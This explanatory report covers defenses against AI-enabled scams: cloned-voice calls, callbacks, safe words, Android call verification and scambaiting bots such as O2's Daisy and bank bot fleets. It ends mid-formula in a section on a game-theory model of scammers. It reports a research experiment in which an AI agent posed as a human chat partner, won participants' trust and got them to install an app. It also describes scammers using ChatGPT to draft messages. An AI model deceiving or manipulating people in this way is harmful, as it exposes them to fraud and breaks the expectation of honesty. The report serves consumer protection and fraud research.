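# Defenses against AI-enabled scams: identity checks, scambaiting bots and scam warnings on phones

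## How AI-enabled scams work and how their losses are counted

An AI-enabled scam is a fraud in which criminals use artificial intelligence to imitate a person, write messages or hold conversations with a victim. The best-known form uses voice cloning, in which AI produces speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of that voice. The schemes are mostly old. Criminals were phoning grandparents and pretending to be a grandchild in jail long before software could imitate the grandchild's voice. AI makes such schemes cheaper to run in bulk and removes some of the clues, such as broken grammar, that used to expose them.

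Three kinds of defense do not require anyone to notice that a voice or message is artificial. Someone who gets a call can check the caller's identity through a second channel. A bot can pose as a victim to waste a scammer's time or get the details of the account that would receive the money. A phone can analyze a call in progress and warn its owner. Any of these can work as designed without reducing people's losses, so it matters how losses are counted.

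### A cloned-voice call from start to finish

In December 2024 the FBI warned in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* that criminals were using short clips of a loved one's voice to pose as a relative in a crisis who needs money at once. For example, a scammer might pose as a retired woman's grandson.

The scammer first needs a sample of the grandson's voice, and a video he has posted publicly may be enough. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned 220 voices with a commercial service, using two short recordings of each speaker. The same company sold instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. None of the three defenses stops a scammer from collecting a sample or cloning the voice.

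Next, the scammer spoofs the caller ID to make the call display a number other than the one it comes from, so the grandson's name can appear on his grandmother's screen. Automatic identity checks on the caller happen at this stage, before she hears anything.

The target then hears a story about a crash, an arrest and a lawyer who needs bail money within the hour. The cloned voice does not have to talk for long, because an accomplice posing as the lawyer can take over. During this part of the call, a phone with scam warnings can check for suspicious patterns in the conversation, such as a stranger pressing for an urgent transfer, whether or not the voice is real.

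The caller also asks her to tell nobody, because one call to the grandson or his parents would end the scam. Out-of-band verification means checking a request through a channel other than the one it arrived on. Here she can use a callback, which means hanging up and dialing a number she already had for her grandson. This works even if the scammer spoofed his number, because spoofing changes what an incoming call displays and does not redirect the calls she makes. The FBI also suggests agreeing on a secret word in advance.

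The last step is the payment. Because she makes it herself, this is an authorized payment scam. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) explains that her bank doesn't see the usual signs of account theft, because the password, device and timing all look normal. The money typically goes to a mule account, which is a bank account, often in someone else's name, that criminals use to receive and move stolen funds. Victims seldom get it back. The paper cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023.

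Scambaiting, which means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or obtain information, also targets the payment step, but on a separate call. A bot takes the place of another target and tries to keep the scammer talking until he names an account. Satyam and colleagues stress that scammers reveal account details only late in a conversation, once they believe the victim is real, so a bot that arouses suspicion early gets no useful information. The grandmother benefits if the bot keeps the scammer who would have called her busy, or if a bank freezes the mule account before her transfer reaches it.

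### Listening for the fake

In its 2024 notice, the FBI also told people to listen closely to tone and word choice to tell a relative from a cloned voice, but experiments give little reason to rely on this.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether listeners could tell AI voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls. They wrote four scripts (a bank alert, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize) and had AI voices and human speakers deliver each one both calmly and urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two people in the United States labeled every clip as AI, human or unsure, and explained their choices.

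Listeners were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers call this below chance, which is misleading because they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. A sounder measure is how often listeners labeled each group of clips AI. The rates were about the same for the AI and human clips, so listeners could barely tell the two groups apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

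Listeners explained that they took an "um", a pause or a stumble as proof of a person, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the human and machine voices. They took flat or very clean delivery as a sign of a machine, though some of the humans spoke that way. Many were confident in their wrong answers. Those who had taken cybersecurity training misjudged 9.6 of the 16 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

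The study is small, and it used generic commercial AI voices, so it does not test whether people can recognize a clone of someone they know. Earlier work by Barrington and colleagues used clones of real people's voices and 604 listeners. In one experiment, people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without any hint that AI might be involved. They accepted a clone as the original speaker about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same" in only 11% of cases, so listeners were not just agreeing to everything. In a second experiment, listeners were asked whether a single clip was real or AI. They correctly identified about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

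The review *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that telling whether a recording is artificial and telling whom it sounds like are separate abilities. A grandmother who answers the phone is using the second, and voice clones are good at sounding like the people they copy.

The main gap is that both experiments used strangers' voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that a partner or close friend would be harder to fool, since people have detailed, robust memories of voices they know well. Preliminary results from the British research center CREST suggest the opposite. Its 120 participants spotted AI samples 63% of the time when the voice was Donald Trump's and about 73% when it belonged to Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. But these were celebrities, not relatives or close friends, so the question looks open. Brief practice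 does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at detecting the voices.

Being able to recognize every synthetic voice would be of limited use against scams, because many scammers speak in their own voices and some honest callers use synthetic ones. One of Bhatti and colleagues' listeners labeled the fake bank call as AI but thought it was the bank's own customer-service system.

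### Scams without a familiar voice

Many AI-enabled scams don't impersonate anyone the victim knows. In romance-baiting, scammers build an online friendship or romance over weeks, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run these schemes, most of them trafficking survivors forced to do the work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on making first contact and building trust, mostly by scripted text chat. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward described daily use of ChatGPT to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. None described a scam run entirely by AI, and they said trafficked labor was still cheaper.

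Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to test whether AI could build a scam victim's trust on its own. Each of 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that split its replies into bursts, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI agent's request, compared with 18% for the human partners. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

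In a group of 22, those percentages come to about ten people against four. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may account for some of the gap. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings, and the human partners lacked a working scammer's months of practice. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that, for a week, an AI agent could hold a stranger's trust at least as well as briefly trained amateurs. Newer models have since surpassed the two it used, so the result probably understates what an agent could do now.

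The three defenses also work differently against such scams. The victim cannot verify an invented person by calling back on an independently obtained number, because there is no such number. A phone that analyzes only voice calls will miss a relationship conducted by text. The scammer still has to reveal where to send the money, and a scambaiting bot can still try to obtain that information.

### What the loss figures count

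Most discussions rely on totals published by two US agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told a congressional committee that consumers had filed 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 1,008,597 complaints and a 26% rise in losses, to $20.877 billion.

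These totals cannot be added together because one loss can appear in both. The FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The totals also differ in coverage, since the FBI's includes crimes against businesses, such as $3 billion lost to business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a work account to redirect payments.

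Neither total measures AI-enabled fraud. For 2025, the FBI separately counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. It counts a complaint as AI-related if the complaint refers to AI, which can lead to both undercounting and overcounting. The count would miss a victim who never suspects that a voice was cloned and doesn't mention AI, but include one who mistakes a good human impression for a clone and reports it as such. It would presumably also include complaints about a fake investment platform that advertises an "AI trading system", even if people wrote every message.

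Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-related losses. The FBI reports just over $5 million for "distress" scams, which include calls that use a grandson's cloned voice. Total losses from these calls may be small, or few victims may recognize or report the use of AI, and the complaints aren't enough to determine which. The breakdown by type is also incomplete, with entries that add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million. This is probably because some complaints aren't assigned a crime type, as the bureau's overall tables fall short of their totals in the same way.

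AI's role is also hard to confirm in individual accounts of scams. A participant in the interview study *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) described a neighbor who lost $15,000 to a fake family emergency call with an AI-generated voice. The only evidence that AI was involved is the participant's account. Phone calls are seldom recorded, and a bank's record of the transfer shows the amount and the recipient, but not how the scammer produced the voice.

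Victims may not report their losses because they feel ashamed, expect no help, or don't know where to complain. Estimates of these unreported losses vary widely. Adults aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimated the real figure at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, or four to 34 times as much, depending on the method, as Fox Business reported in *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) used the FBI's data to estimate losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate depends on an uncertain multiplier as well as on uncertain judgments about what counts as AI-related.

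Another reason national totals are a poor test of any defense is that a few very large losses dominate them. Fox Business reported that losses above $100,000 made up about 68% of the money older Americans reported losing. A defense could prevent thousands of $2,000 losses and barely change the total. A rise in the total in the year a defense came into use also does not show that the defense failed, since losses might have risen further without it.

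### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about a defense comes in four grades, here from weakest to strongest.

- Activity counts record what the defense did: calls a bot answered, hours it kept scammers talking, warnings a phone displayed. They establish that people used it.
- Behavior in simulations covers what people do in an experiment, such as hanging up on a staged scam call. Researchers can control the conditions closely, but participants have little at stake.
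- Behavior in the field covers what people do when a real scammer calls: whether they end the call, ring the relative or cancel the transfer. Some of them would have stopped anyway, and some will pay the next caller.
- Losses compared with a credible control means the money lost by people who had the defense, set against the money lost by similar people who did not. Random assignment is the surest way to make the groups similar.

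Many of the large sums in announcements are estimates of prevented losses, usually calculated by multiplying the number of warnings or interventions by an average loss. Without a control group, these estimates count interventions and assume how much each one saved. The FBI, for instance, credits Operation Level Up, its effort against cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. The operation may well have saved people a great deal of money, but the amount depends on what they would have gone on to pay, which nobody observed.

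## Callbacks, safe words and automatic caller checks

A callback takes a few minutes and requires only a phone. The number must come from a source the caller did not influence, such as the target's own contact list for a relative or the back of her card for a bank. If nobody answers, she tries another person who would know whether the caller's story is true, and she pays nothing until she reaches someone.

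A callback relies on a person willing to hang up, a number that came from a source other than the caller, and a phone that connects to the number dialed.

### How a callback fails

Scammers can plant false numbers where people look for real ones. A search for a bank's customer-service line may turn up an advertisement or a copied website that lists the scammer's number. Victims who place the call themselves are probably more inclined to trust whoever answers. In July 2026 the FBI described a similar trick involving its own Internet Crime Complaint Center. Criminals had copied the center's website and used AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader to send people to it. The FBI told people to type the real address themselves and to avoid "sponsored" search results, which it said usually come from imitators.

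People don't have to search for a number to call back if it is printed on a card, saved in advance or short enough to memorize. The British consumer group Which? says in its guide *New Nationwide call checker tool* that customers of many UK banks can dial 159, tell an automated system which bank they want, and ask the staff there whether a call was genuine.

Malware can connect a caller to a scammer even when she dials the right number. If a scammer persuades her to install an app and let it manage her calls, the app can redirect a call to her bank to an accomplice while the screen still shows the bank's number. Calling from a different phone avoids this.

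A callback also doesn't protect a victim who stays on the line. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025), 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent-living facility in the northeastern United States discussed fake calls from relatives. Many already contacted family members directly when something looked suspicious. One suggested asking the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, then phoning that person. Others pointed out that checking with relatives fails if those relatives can't be reached at once. Some had followed their families' advice to stop answering unknown callers, but this made them miss time-sensitive medical messages.

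### The FBI's advice of December 3, 2024

The FBI notice that warned of cloned voices of relatives ends with seven tips, two of them about verification. One is to have a secret word with family. The other is to hang up, look up the contact details of the bank or organization the caller claims to represent, and call it directly.

Two more tips are to listen for a cloned voice and to check images and video for a list of flaws that can reveal a fake. The FBI also suggests limiting what you post of your face and voice, making accounts private and accepting only followers you know. The last two tips are never to share sensitive information with people you have met only online or by phone, and not to send money, gift cards, cryptocurrency or other assets to them or to anyone you don't know.

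The callback tip covers only banks and other organizations, although relatives are easier to call back because their numbers are usually already in the phone. Following the tip also involves researching the contact, a step scammers can exploit by planting fake numbers. It would be safer to recommend using the number on a bank card or statement.

### Safe words as shared secrets

A safe word is a password that two or more people agree on in advance. A caller who claims to be one of them has to give it, so a scammer who has cloned that person's voice would still need to know the word.

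The usual advice on choosing a safe word is sensible. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* recommends something simple but random, different from your other passwords, shared in person and changed occasionally. Anyone who must write it down should use paper. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's website, StaySafeOnline, also advises avoiding birthdays and pet names, using different words for different groups, and practicing.

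The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* warns against prompting a caller with personal information, so "What's our word?" is a better way to ask for the safe word than "Is it the one about Grandpa's boat?" Only the person who receives the call should ask. Otherwise a scammer could phone the grandson in his grandmother's voice, ask him for the word, and later use it on her.

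One problem with safe words is that people forget them, because they almost never use them. Hany Farid, who has studied audio deepfakes and has a code word with his wife, advises couples to quiz each other occasionally, in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*.

People also panic, and Farid's endorsement of code words assumes that they have the clarity of mind to ask for one. Jennifer DeStefano, who got a call from supposed kidnappers that used a clone of her 15-year-old daughter's voice, told a US Senate subcommittee that people more than likely never stop a desperate relative to check who they are. The voice completely deceived her before she found out that her daughter was safe on a ski trip.

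A safe word can also leak. One of the magazine's editors proposed a question that only her family could answer, and a relative then typed the answer into a group text. Another editor and his brother instead share an authenticator app that generates a new six-digit code at short intervals. One brother asks for "your number", the other reads out the first three digits, and the first replies with the last three. This lets each brother check the other, and a code that somebody overhears soon becomes useless. The method suits two people who always have their phones with them, but it is probably too demanding for most grandparents.

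A scammer posing as a grandson may also have an excuse for not giving the word. He may say that he has a concussion or that the police are listening, or he may pass the phone to a supposed lawyer, whom nobody would expect to know a family secret. Families can guard against this by treating a missing word as a failed check, whatever the reason, and calling back. This delays a real grandson who has forgotten the word by only a few minutes. Starling Bank similarly tells people to end the call, pay nothing and reach the person another way.

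Participants in LaRubbio and colleagues' focus groups liked shared knowledge as a defense, and many had already agreed on code words with their families. One described a caller who said, "grandma, you don't know my name?" She replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. But she was already wary. As the researchers note, a safe word helps only people who are suspicious enough to ask for it, and better voice clones arouse less suspicion. A family can reduce this problem by agreeing to ask for the word whenever a call involves money, however normal the call sounds.

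Safe words don't help against strangers such as a courier, a tax official or a new online friend, because people have to agree on them beforehand. A fake bank employee can also say that the bank doesn't use them. Safe words therefore don't protect against a large share of scams. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll of 1,133 US adults, the most common attempts concerned package deliveries and banks, loans or credit cards. Among people who had encountered scam attempts, 21% of those aged 60 or over reported impersonations of a friend or relative, compared with 6% of those under 30.

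### Arup, Ferrari and a rule for payments

Companies face the same problem with larger sums. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that he put aside his suspicions and sent about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transactions.

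The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that doesn't name the company, explains how the meeting worked. Police believe the fraudsters made the video in advance from public footage and recordings of the officer's voice. Nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message, directing the money to five local bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud through out-of-band verification when he checked with the head office in the UK, but the money had already gone.

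The Ferrari case, in July 2024, began in much the same way. An executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number and profile picture were unfamiliar. In a follow-up call, a voice with Vigna's southern Italian accent said the matter was too confidential for his usual number and required a currency-hedge transaction. The executive noticed slight mechanical intonations, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days before, at which point the caller hung up. This account comes from *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the episode. Ferrari declined to comment.

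The Ferrari executive's question was good because the answer was recent, private and unlikely to appear online, though an intruder who had read Vigna's messages might also have known about the book. A live question would also have exposed the Arup meeting as fake, since a recording can't answer. But the Ferrari executive asked only because he had become suspicious, and the Arup employee went ahead despite being suspicious. A company can't rely on every employee to have doubts and act on them.

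A better rule is to verify every request to pay a new account or to move more than a set amount, whether or not it seems odd. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues more generally, using a principle from network security, that any voice or image should be treated as possibly fake until someone verifies it. For payments, the employee confirms the request through a second channel, using contact details from the company's own records, and a second person must then approve the transfer.

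These requirements cover different failures. The second channel exposes an impostor only if the employee uses it. The second approver helps when the employee skips the call because he is convinced the request is real or afraid of breaching a confidence. An approver who takes a colleague's word adds little, so he should see proof of the confirmation or make the call himself. Secrecy can't be a reason for an exception, because both impostors asked for it. Neither account of the Arup fraud explains what approvals the 15 transfers went through, so it isn't clear whether the firm lacked such a rule or the employee found a way around it.

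Households can copy part of this. Which? reports that the British bank Monzo lets customers nominate a friend or relative who must approve large transfers.

### Checks that the phone makes by itself

Two Android features from 2026 automate the callback by contacting the supposed caller through a route that the scammer doesn't control. The person who answers the call doesn't have to be suspicious for the check to happen.

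Google announced verified financial calls in May, for phones with Android 11 or later. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* names Revolut, Itaú and Nubank as the first participating companies, with more banks to follow later in the year. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes the process:

1. A call arrives that appears to come from the customer's bank.
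2. Android queries the bank's official app on the phone to find out whether the bank is really calling.
3. If the bank confirms the call, it continues. If not, Android ends it and notifies the customer that it has blocked a potentially fraudulent call.

Banks can also mark some numbers as inbound-only, meaning customers can call them but the bank never calls from them. The phone ends any incoming call that displays such a number.

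The feature works only if the customer has installed the bank's app and signed in at some point, and if the country, carrier and bank all support it. Android checks only calls that appear to come from the bank's number, so the feature can't catch a scammer who calls from an ordinary mobile number and says he works in the bank's fraud department. Android ends unconfirmed calls automatically, so the victim doesn't have to decide whether to hang up, but a fault in the bank's system could cut off a genuine call. Google's description gives no false-alarm rate.

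Fake call detection, which Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026), in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, announced for Google on June 2, does a similar job for friends and relatives:

1. When a contact calls, their phone silently sends a confirmation to the recipient's phone. It travels over RCS, a messaging standard, with end-to-end encryption.
2. If the call displays the contact's number but no confirmation arrives, the recipient's phone queries the contact's actual phone.
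3. If that phone replies that it isn't making a call, the recipient sees a warning to hang up.

The feature is on by default and requires Android 12 or later. Both people must use Google's phone, contacts and messages apps, with RCS. The feature can't protect a grandmother with an Android phone from a scammer who spoofs the number of her grandson's iPhone. Google built it on an open standard so that other companies could adopt it, which would close this gap. The warning depends on a reply from the contact's phone, so it presumably won't appear if that phone is switched off or out of range.

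Calls from unknown numbers are a bigger gap, because the phone has no saved contact to check with. A scammer can say that he broke his phone and borrowed a stranger's. Neither Android feature would have flagged the Ferrari impostor, who used an unfamiliar number and had an excuse for it, or the Arup fraudsters, who used email and video. If the features make spoofing harder, scammers will have more reason to use such excuses.

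Revolut introduced its own check on January 13, 2026. According to Revolut (2026), the banking app detects when a customer opens it during a call, including a call in another app, and displays a banner stating whether the call is with Revolut. The timing is good because people often open a banking app to make the payment a scammer has asked for. The check was active for all iPhone customers at launch, but Android users have to switch it on. It can expose a caller posing as a Revolut employee, whatever number they use, but not one posing as a customer's grandson, because the customer already knows that call isn't with Revolut.

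Which? reports that Barclays, Monzo, Nationwide and Starling offer related checks, but customers have to do most of them themselves. Someone who believes she is talking to her bank has little reason to check.

### Evidence on habits, training and losses

Safe words remain standard advice, but it is much less clear how many families have one. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion recommended them in October 2026 (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*). Starling Bank, which promotes safe phrases, commissioned a survey of more than 3,000 UK adults in August 2024. CNN (2024) reports that 46% didn't know voice-cloning scams existed, and that 8% would send a friend or relative whatever they asked for even if the call seemed strange. These figures measure awareness and intentions, not how many people have agreed on a phrase. The bank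 also reports that 28% of respondents believed they had been targeted in the past year, but says its own customers haven't reported voice cloning as an issue. Some respondents may have mistaken ordinary scam calls for cloned ones.

Two Japanese surveys of victims of phone scams and similar frauds, with or without AI, suggest that general warnings reach people without protecting them. In a survey of 106 victims published by Kagoshima Prefecture, about 84% had received warnings about such scams, and 88% of those who answered had thought they wouldn't be fooled. About half felt no suspicion at first contact, and 63% consulted nobody. The Shiga Prefectural Police (2023) found that 100 of 104 victims knew of this kind of fraud, but 77 of those 100 hadn't known about the particular trick used on them.

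Both surveys included only victims, so they can't show whether warnings work. The warnings made no difference if 84% of people who escaped the scams had also received them, but they may have helped a good deal if 95% had. Still, the results support routines that don't require people to recognize the trick, such as calling back before making any payment.

Training has better evidence, though for a different skill. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to three groups. One played a 15-minute mobile game that simulated scams and explained the manipulation in each, such as false urgency or appeals to authority. Another spent about 10 minutes on awareness videos and safety tips. The control group played an unrelated browser game. Everyone judged five scam scenarios and five genuine ones before and after these activities.

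The scam game moderately improved people's ability to spot scams compared with the control group, and the awareness material improved it less. The game's benefit was still present 21 days later, but the study's design shows a follow-up only for the two trained groups, with no untrained group for comparison. Both kinds of training also made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards, but this had faded by the follow-up. The participants knew they were taking a test and had no money at risk. The study didn't test whether anyone would hang up on a frightened relative's voice and call back.

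Banks have published mostly activity counts and estimates of prevented losses. Monzo told Which? that customers had reported more than 18,000 fraud attempts identified through its call check since 2023, but it did not say how many of those customers would otherwise have paid. Nationwide estimates that it prevents £300,000 of losses a month through a separate service, in which staff discuss worrying payments with customers. Revolut says its fraud systems as a whole saved customers more than £600 million in 2024, before its call check existed.

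None of these studies or figures compares financial losses between people who use a callback, a safe word or an automatic check and similar people who don't, and there appears to be no published trial that does. A trial of safe words would need a very large number of families, because few will get a cloned-voice call in any given year. Banks could test their own checks more easily, because they already record which customers report losses and could switch a new check on for a random half of their customers first.

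## Bots that talk to scammers

Scambaiting has two aims, wasting a scammer's time and identifying the mule account he uses to receive money, and they call for different bots. A time-wasting bot does best if it never reaches the payment stage, while a bot that collects account details has to seem ready to pay. Wasting a scammer's time may spare the next person he would have called, while getting his account closed protects everyone he would have told to pay into it.

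### From Lenny to Daisy

An early time-wasting bot called Lenny plays recorded clips instead of AI-generated speech. It picks from sixteen clips of a slow-speaking old man who struggles with technology, according to 9to5Mac's *UK carrier O2 creates AI grandmother Daisy to waste scammers’ time*. PhoneArena's *Meet Daisy* reports that Lenny sometimes kept scammers on the line for over an hour.

The British mobile operator O2 announced a successor, an AI "granny" called Daisy, on November 14, 2024. According to Virgin Media O2, the operator's parent company, one AI model turns the caller's speech into text, a language model with an added "personality" writes a reply, and a third model speaks it. Each step adds a delay. *Daisy vs Scammers*, the makers' Shorty Awards entry, says an elderly character helps hide the delay because people forgive an old woman for answering slowly. In *Fighting Fraud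 with an AI Grandma*, a talk by two of the makers, Hopkins and Legarth say the team cloned the voice from hours of a real grandmother's everyday conversation.

Daisy answers calls to its own phone numbers and doesn't intercept calls to O2's customers, so O2 had to get scammers to call it. Popular Science's *This AI-generated grandma thwarts scammers with long stories about her cat* reports that people who disrupt scam networks helped O2 add the numbers to lists that scammers work from, a practice known as number seeding. Daisy then told callers about knitting, family and a cat named Fluffy, and sometimes gave them made-up bank details.

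O2 said at launch that Daisy had kept "numerous fraudsters" on calls for 40 minutes at a time. That seems to be close to the maximum, since two weeks later The New Daily (2024) reported more than 1,000 conversations, the longest about 40 minutes. In January 2025 Virgin Media O2 put the total at "hundreds of hours". If that means 300 hours over 1,000 calls, the average call lasted 18 minutes, which is believable. But one of the scam compounds described earlier had about 300 staff, who would work 2,400 hours in one eight-hour day.

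O2 also said in the launch announcement that Daisy had prevented scammers from targeting real victims, but it published no measure of how many people Daisy protected or how much money it saved them. The award entry lists wasting scammers' time last of five objectives, after reach, reputation, public sentiment and awareness of how to report scams, and the only result it gives for that objective is the number of calls. The publicity may have done more good than the calls. According to the entry, awareness of 7726, the British number for reporting scam calls and texts, rose from 18% to 26%, and reports to it rose 8% in a month. Hopkins and Legarth put the rise in reports at 44%, and it isn't clear why the figures differ.

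It is also unclear whether Daisy still takes calls. Willison (2025), in *O2 unveils Daisy, the AI granny wasting scammers’ time*, found it hard to tell whether Daisy was a sincere long-term project or a short-term marketing gimmick. The call count was "more than 1,000" two weeks after launch, and both the January 2025 update and the award entry give the same figure. O2 doesn't appear to have announced a later total or an end to the project. Jackson (2026), in *O2 UK deploys free AI-powered scam call protection for all customers*, reports that O2 rolled out a newer, free AI service in October 2026 that protects customers' own calls. Barlow (2026), in *Scammers have met their match*, describes another provider's service that lets people use multiple AI grannies against unwanted callers.

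O2 reported in its January update that scammers had begun to recognize Daisy. Any bot with a single voice and character becomes less effective as scammers tell each other about it.

### Apate.ai and the value of a scammer's time

Apate.ai, a spin-off of Macquarie University in Australia, runs bots with many characters. Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest bank, piloted them in late 2024 and announced a fleet of thousands of bot profiles in June 2025 (CommBank, 2025). Asian Banking & Finance's *CBA deploys AI bot army to study scam attacks* reports 10,000 voice bots and 2,500 message bots. The bots have logged 272,000 conversations with scammers, according to ReverseAU's *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*.

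In *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, Lacsina makes the largest claim, about bots that banks and telecom companies use, which are probably Apate.ai's. The 17 years are spread over 2.5 million conversations, an average of about three and a half minutes each. Counted around the clock, 17 years equals a year's work by about 75 full-time employees. That is far more time than Daisy wasted, but only a quarter of the staff of that one compound.

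These are activity counts, and they presumably come from the companies that sell or use the bots. CommBank argues that every minute a scammer spends with a bot is a minute he isn't targeting an Australian. That is true, but whether it saves anyone's money depends on what limits the number of people scammers can defraud. ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025) points out that scammers often dial huge numbers of phones automatically and put a person on the line only for the few people who might fall for the scam. If the scammers have more promising targets than staff, a bot takes up time they would have spent on a real victim, but if the staff are waiting for the next promising target, the bot mostly fills idle time. And if an AI agent does the scammer's talking, an extra hour of conversation costs almost nothing.

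Apate.ai's bots also gather information, which Macquarie University says can include new scam campaigns and the names of the organizations scammers are impersonating. Broker News' *CommBank deploys AI-powered bots to outsmart scammers* reports that this information feeds directly into CommBank's scam controls, though the bank doesn't disclose its methods.

### Asking where to send the money

The best public data on collecting the accounts scammers use to receive money comes from email. In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) analyzed five months of messages from a working system that used a ChatGPT model to play ten victims. Siadati works at Cybera, a cybersecurity company active in this field, so the study isn't fully independent of the industry.

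The system sent the first message to 2,638 addresses that spam traps and other scambaiting platforms had linked to scams. Scammers replied from 1,285 of them (48.7%). About half of the addresses that never replied were already inactive. In 466 conversations (17.7% of all addresses contacted), the scammer disclosed a mule account, which typically took eight messages and 3.3 days.

The paper more prominently reports a success rate of 31.7% of answered approaches, which doesn't fit these numbers, because 466 out of 1,285 is 36.3%. The lower rate matches 1,468 answered approaches, the total left after subtracting the 1,170 that the paper elsewhere lists as unanswered. Another passage reports 509 successes in 1,599 conversations. The 17.7% rate is the better figure, since it doesn't depend on how many scammers answered. However, it is a share of conversations, and several scammers could have named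 the same account.

For the first 120 days, a person checked each of the bot's messages before it went out but didn't change the wording. For the last 34 days, operators could also edit, and they sent 69% of the suggested replies as written. The share of approaches that produced a bank account number was almost the same with editing (17.3%) as without it (17.8%). Scammers disclosed accounts sooner with editing, after 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, but the shorter period may have left some slow disclosures uncounted. Over the whole deployment, operators checked about 20 outgoing messages for each successful conversation, which is a modest amount of work if a bank then acts on the account number.

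Romance-baiting scams take much longer to reach the payment stage. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system from the University of California San Diego that waits for these scammers to make contact. It posed as 37 invented people with AI-generated selfies and accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. When a scammer asked to move to a private messaging app, the bot could continue on WhatsApp. If the scammer asked for money, the bot was instructed to fail to complete the payment, for example by claiming to have forgotten a password, so that the scammer would suggest another method and reveal another account. It refused gift cards because bank and cryptocurrency payments are easier to trace.

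Over seven weeks in 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and Chatterbox engaged 568 of them. Excluding the briefest exchanges, conversations averaged 44 messages over almost eight days. Scammers gave cryptocurrency addresses in 2.9% of conversations and accounts on the payment service Cash App in 3.7%, typically after 70 messages or more, so most conversations ended before payment details would usually come up. These rates are far lower than in the email deployment, but Chatterbox was designed to study how scammers work, and the scammers it targeted deliberately delayed talking about money.

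Chatterbox's language model cost about $2 a day at peak use, not counting phones or staff. People still had to approve the early exchanges, and later check in after every ten messages from the scammer. In most conversations, the scammer asked a question to test whether the target was real, and in a fifth, the scammer asked for a selfie. Some scammers sent "alaye", a code word that Nigerian scammers use to recognize each other. The bot replied that it didn't know the word, as a real victim would have.

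### When scammers expect bots

If bots become common, scammers will have more reason to look for them. In November 2026, Satyam and colleagues published a game-theory model of what might happen. The group includes all three researchers from the email study.

The scammer in the model doesn't know whether he is talking to a real victim or a bot. He moves from building trust to telling his story, asking for payment and finally naming an account, and he can give up at any point. Each exchange gives him a green, yellow or red signal. He uses it to update *p*, the probability that the target is real, with Bayes' rule:

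new *p* = (*v* × *p*) / (*v* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*))

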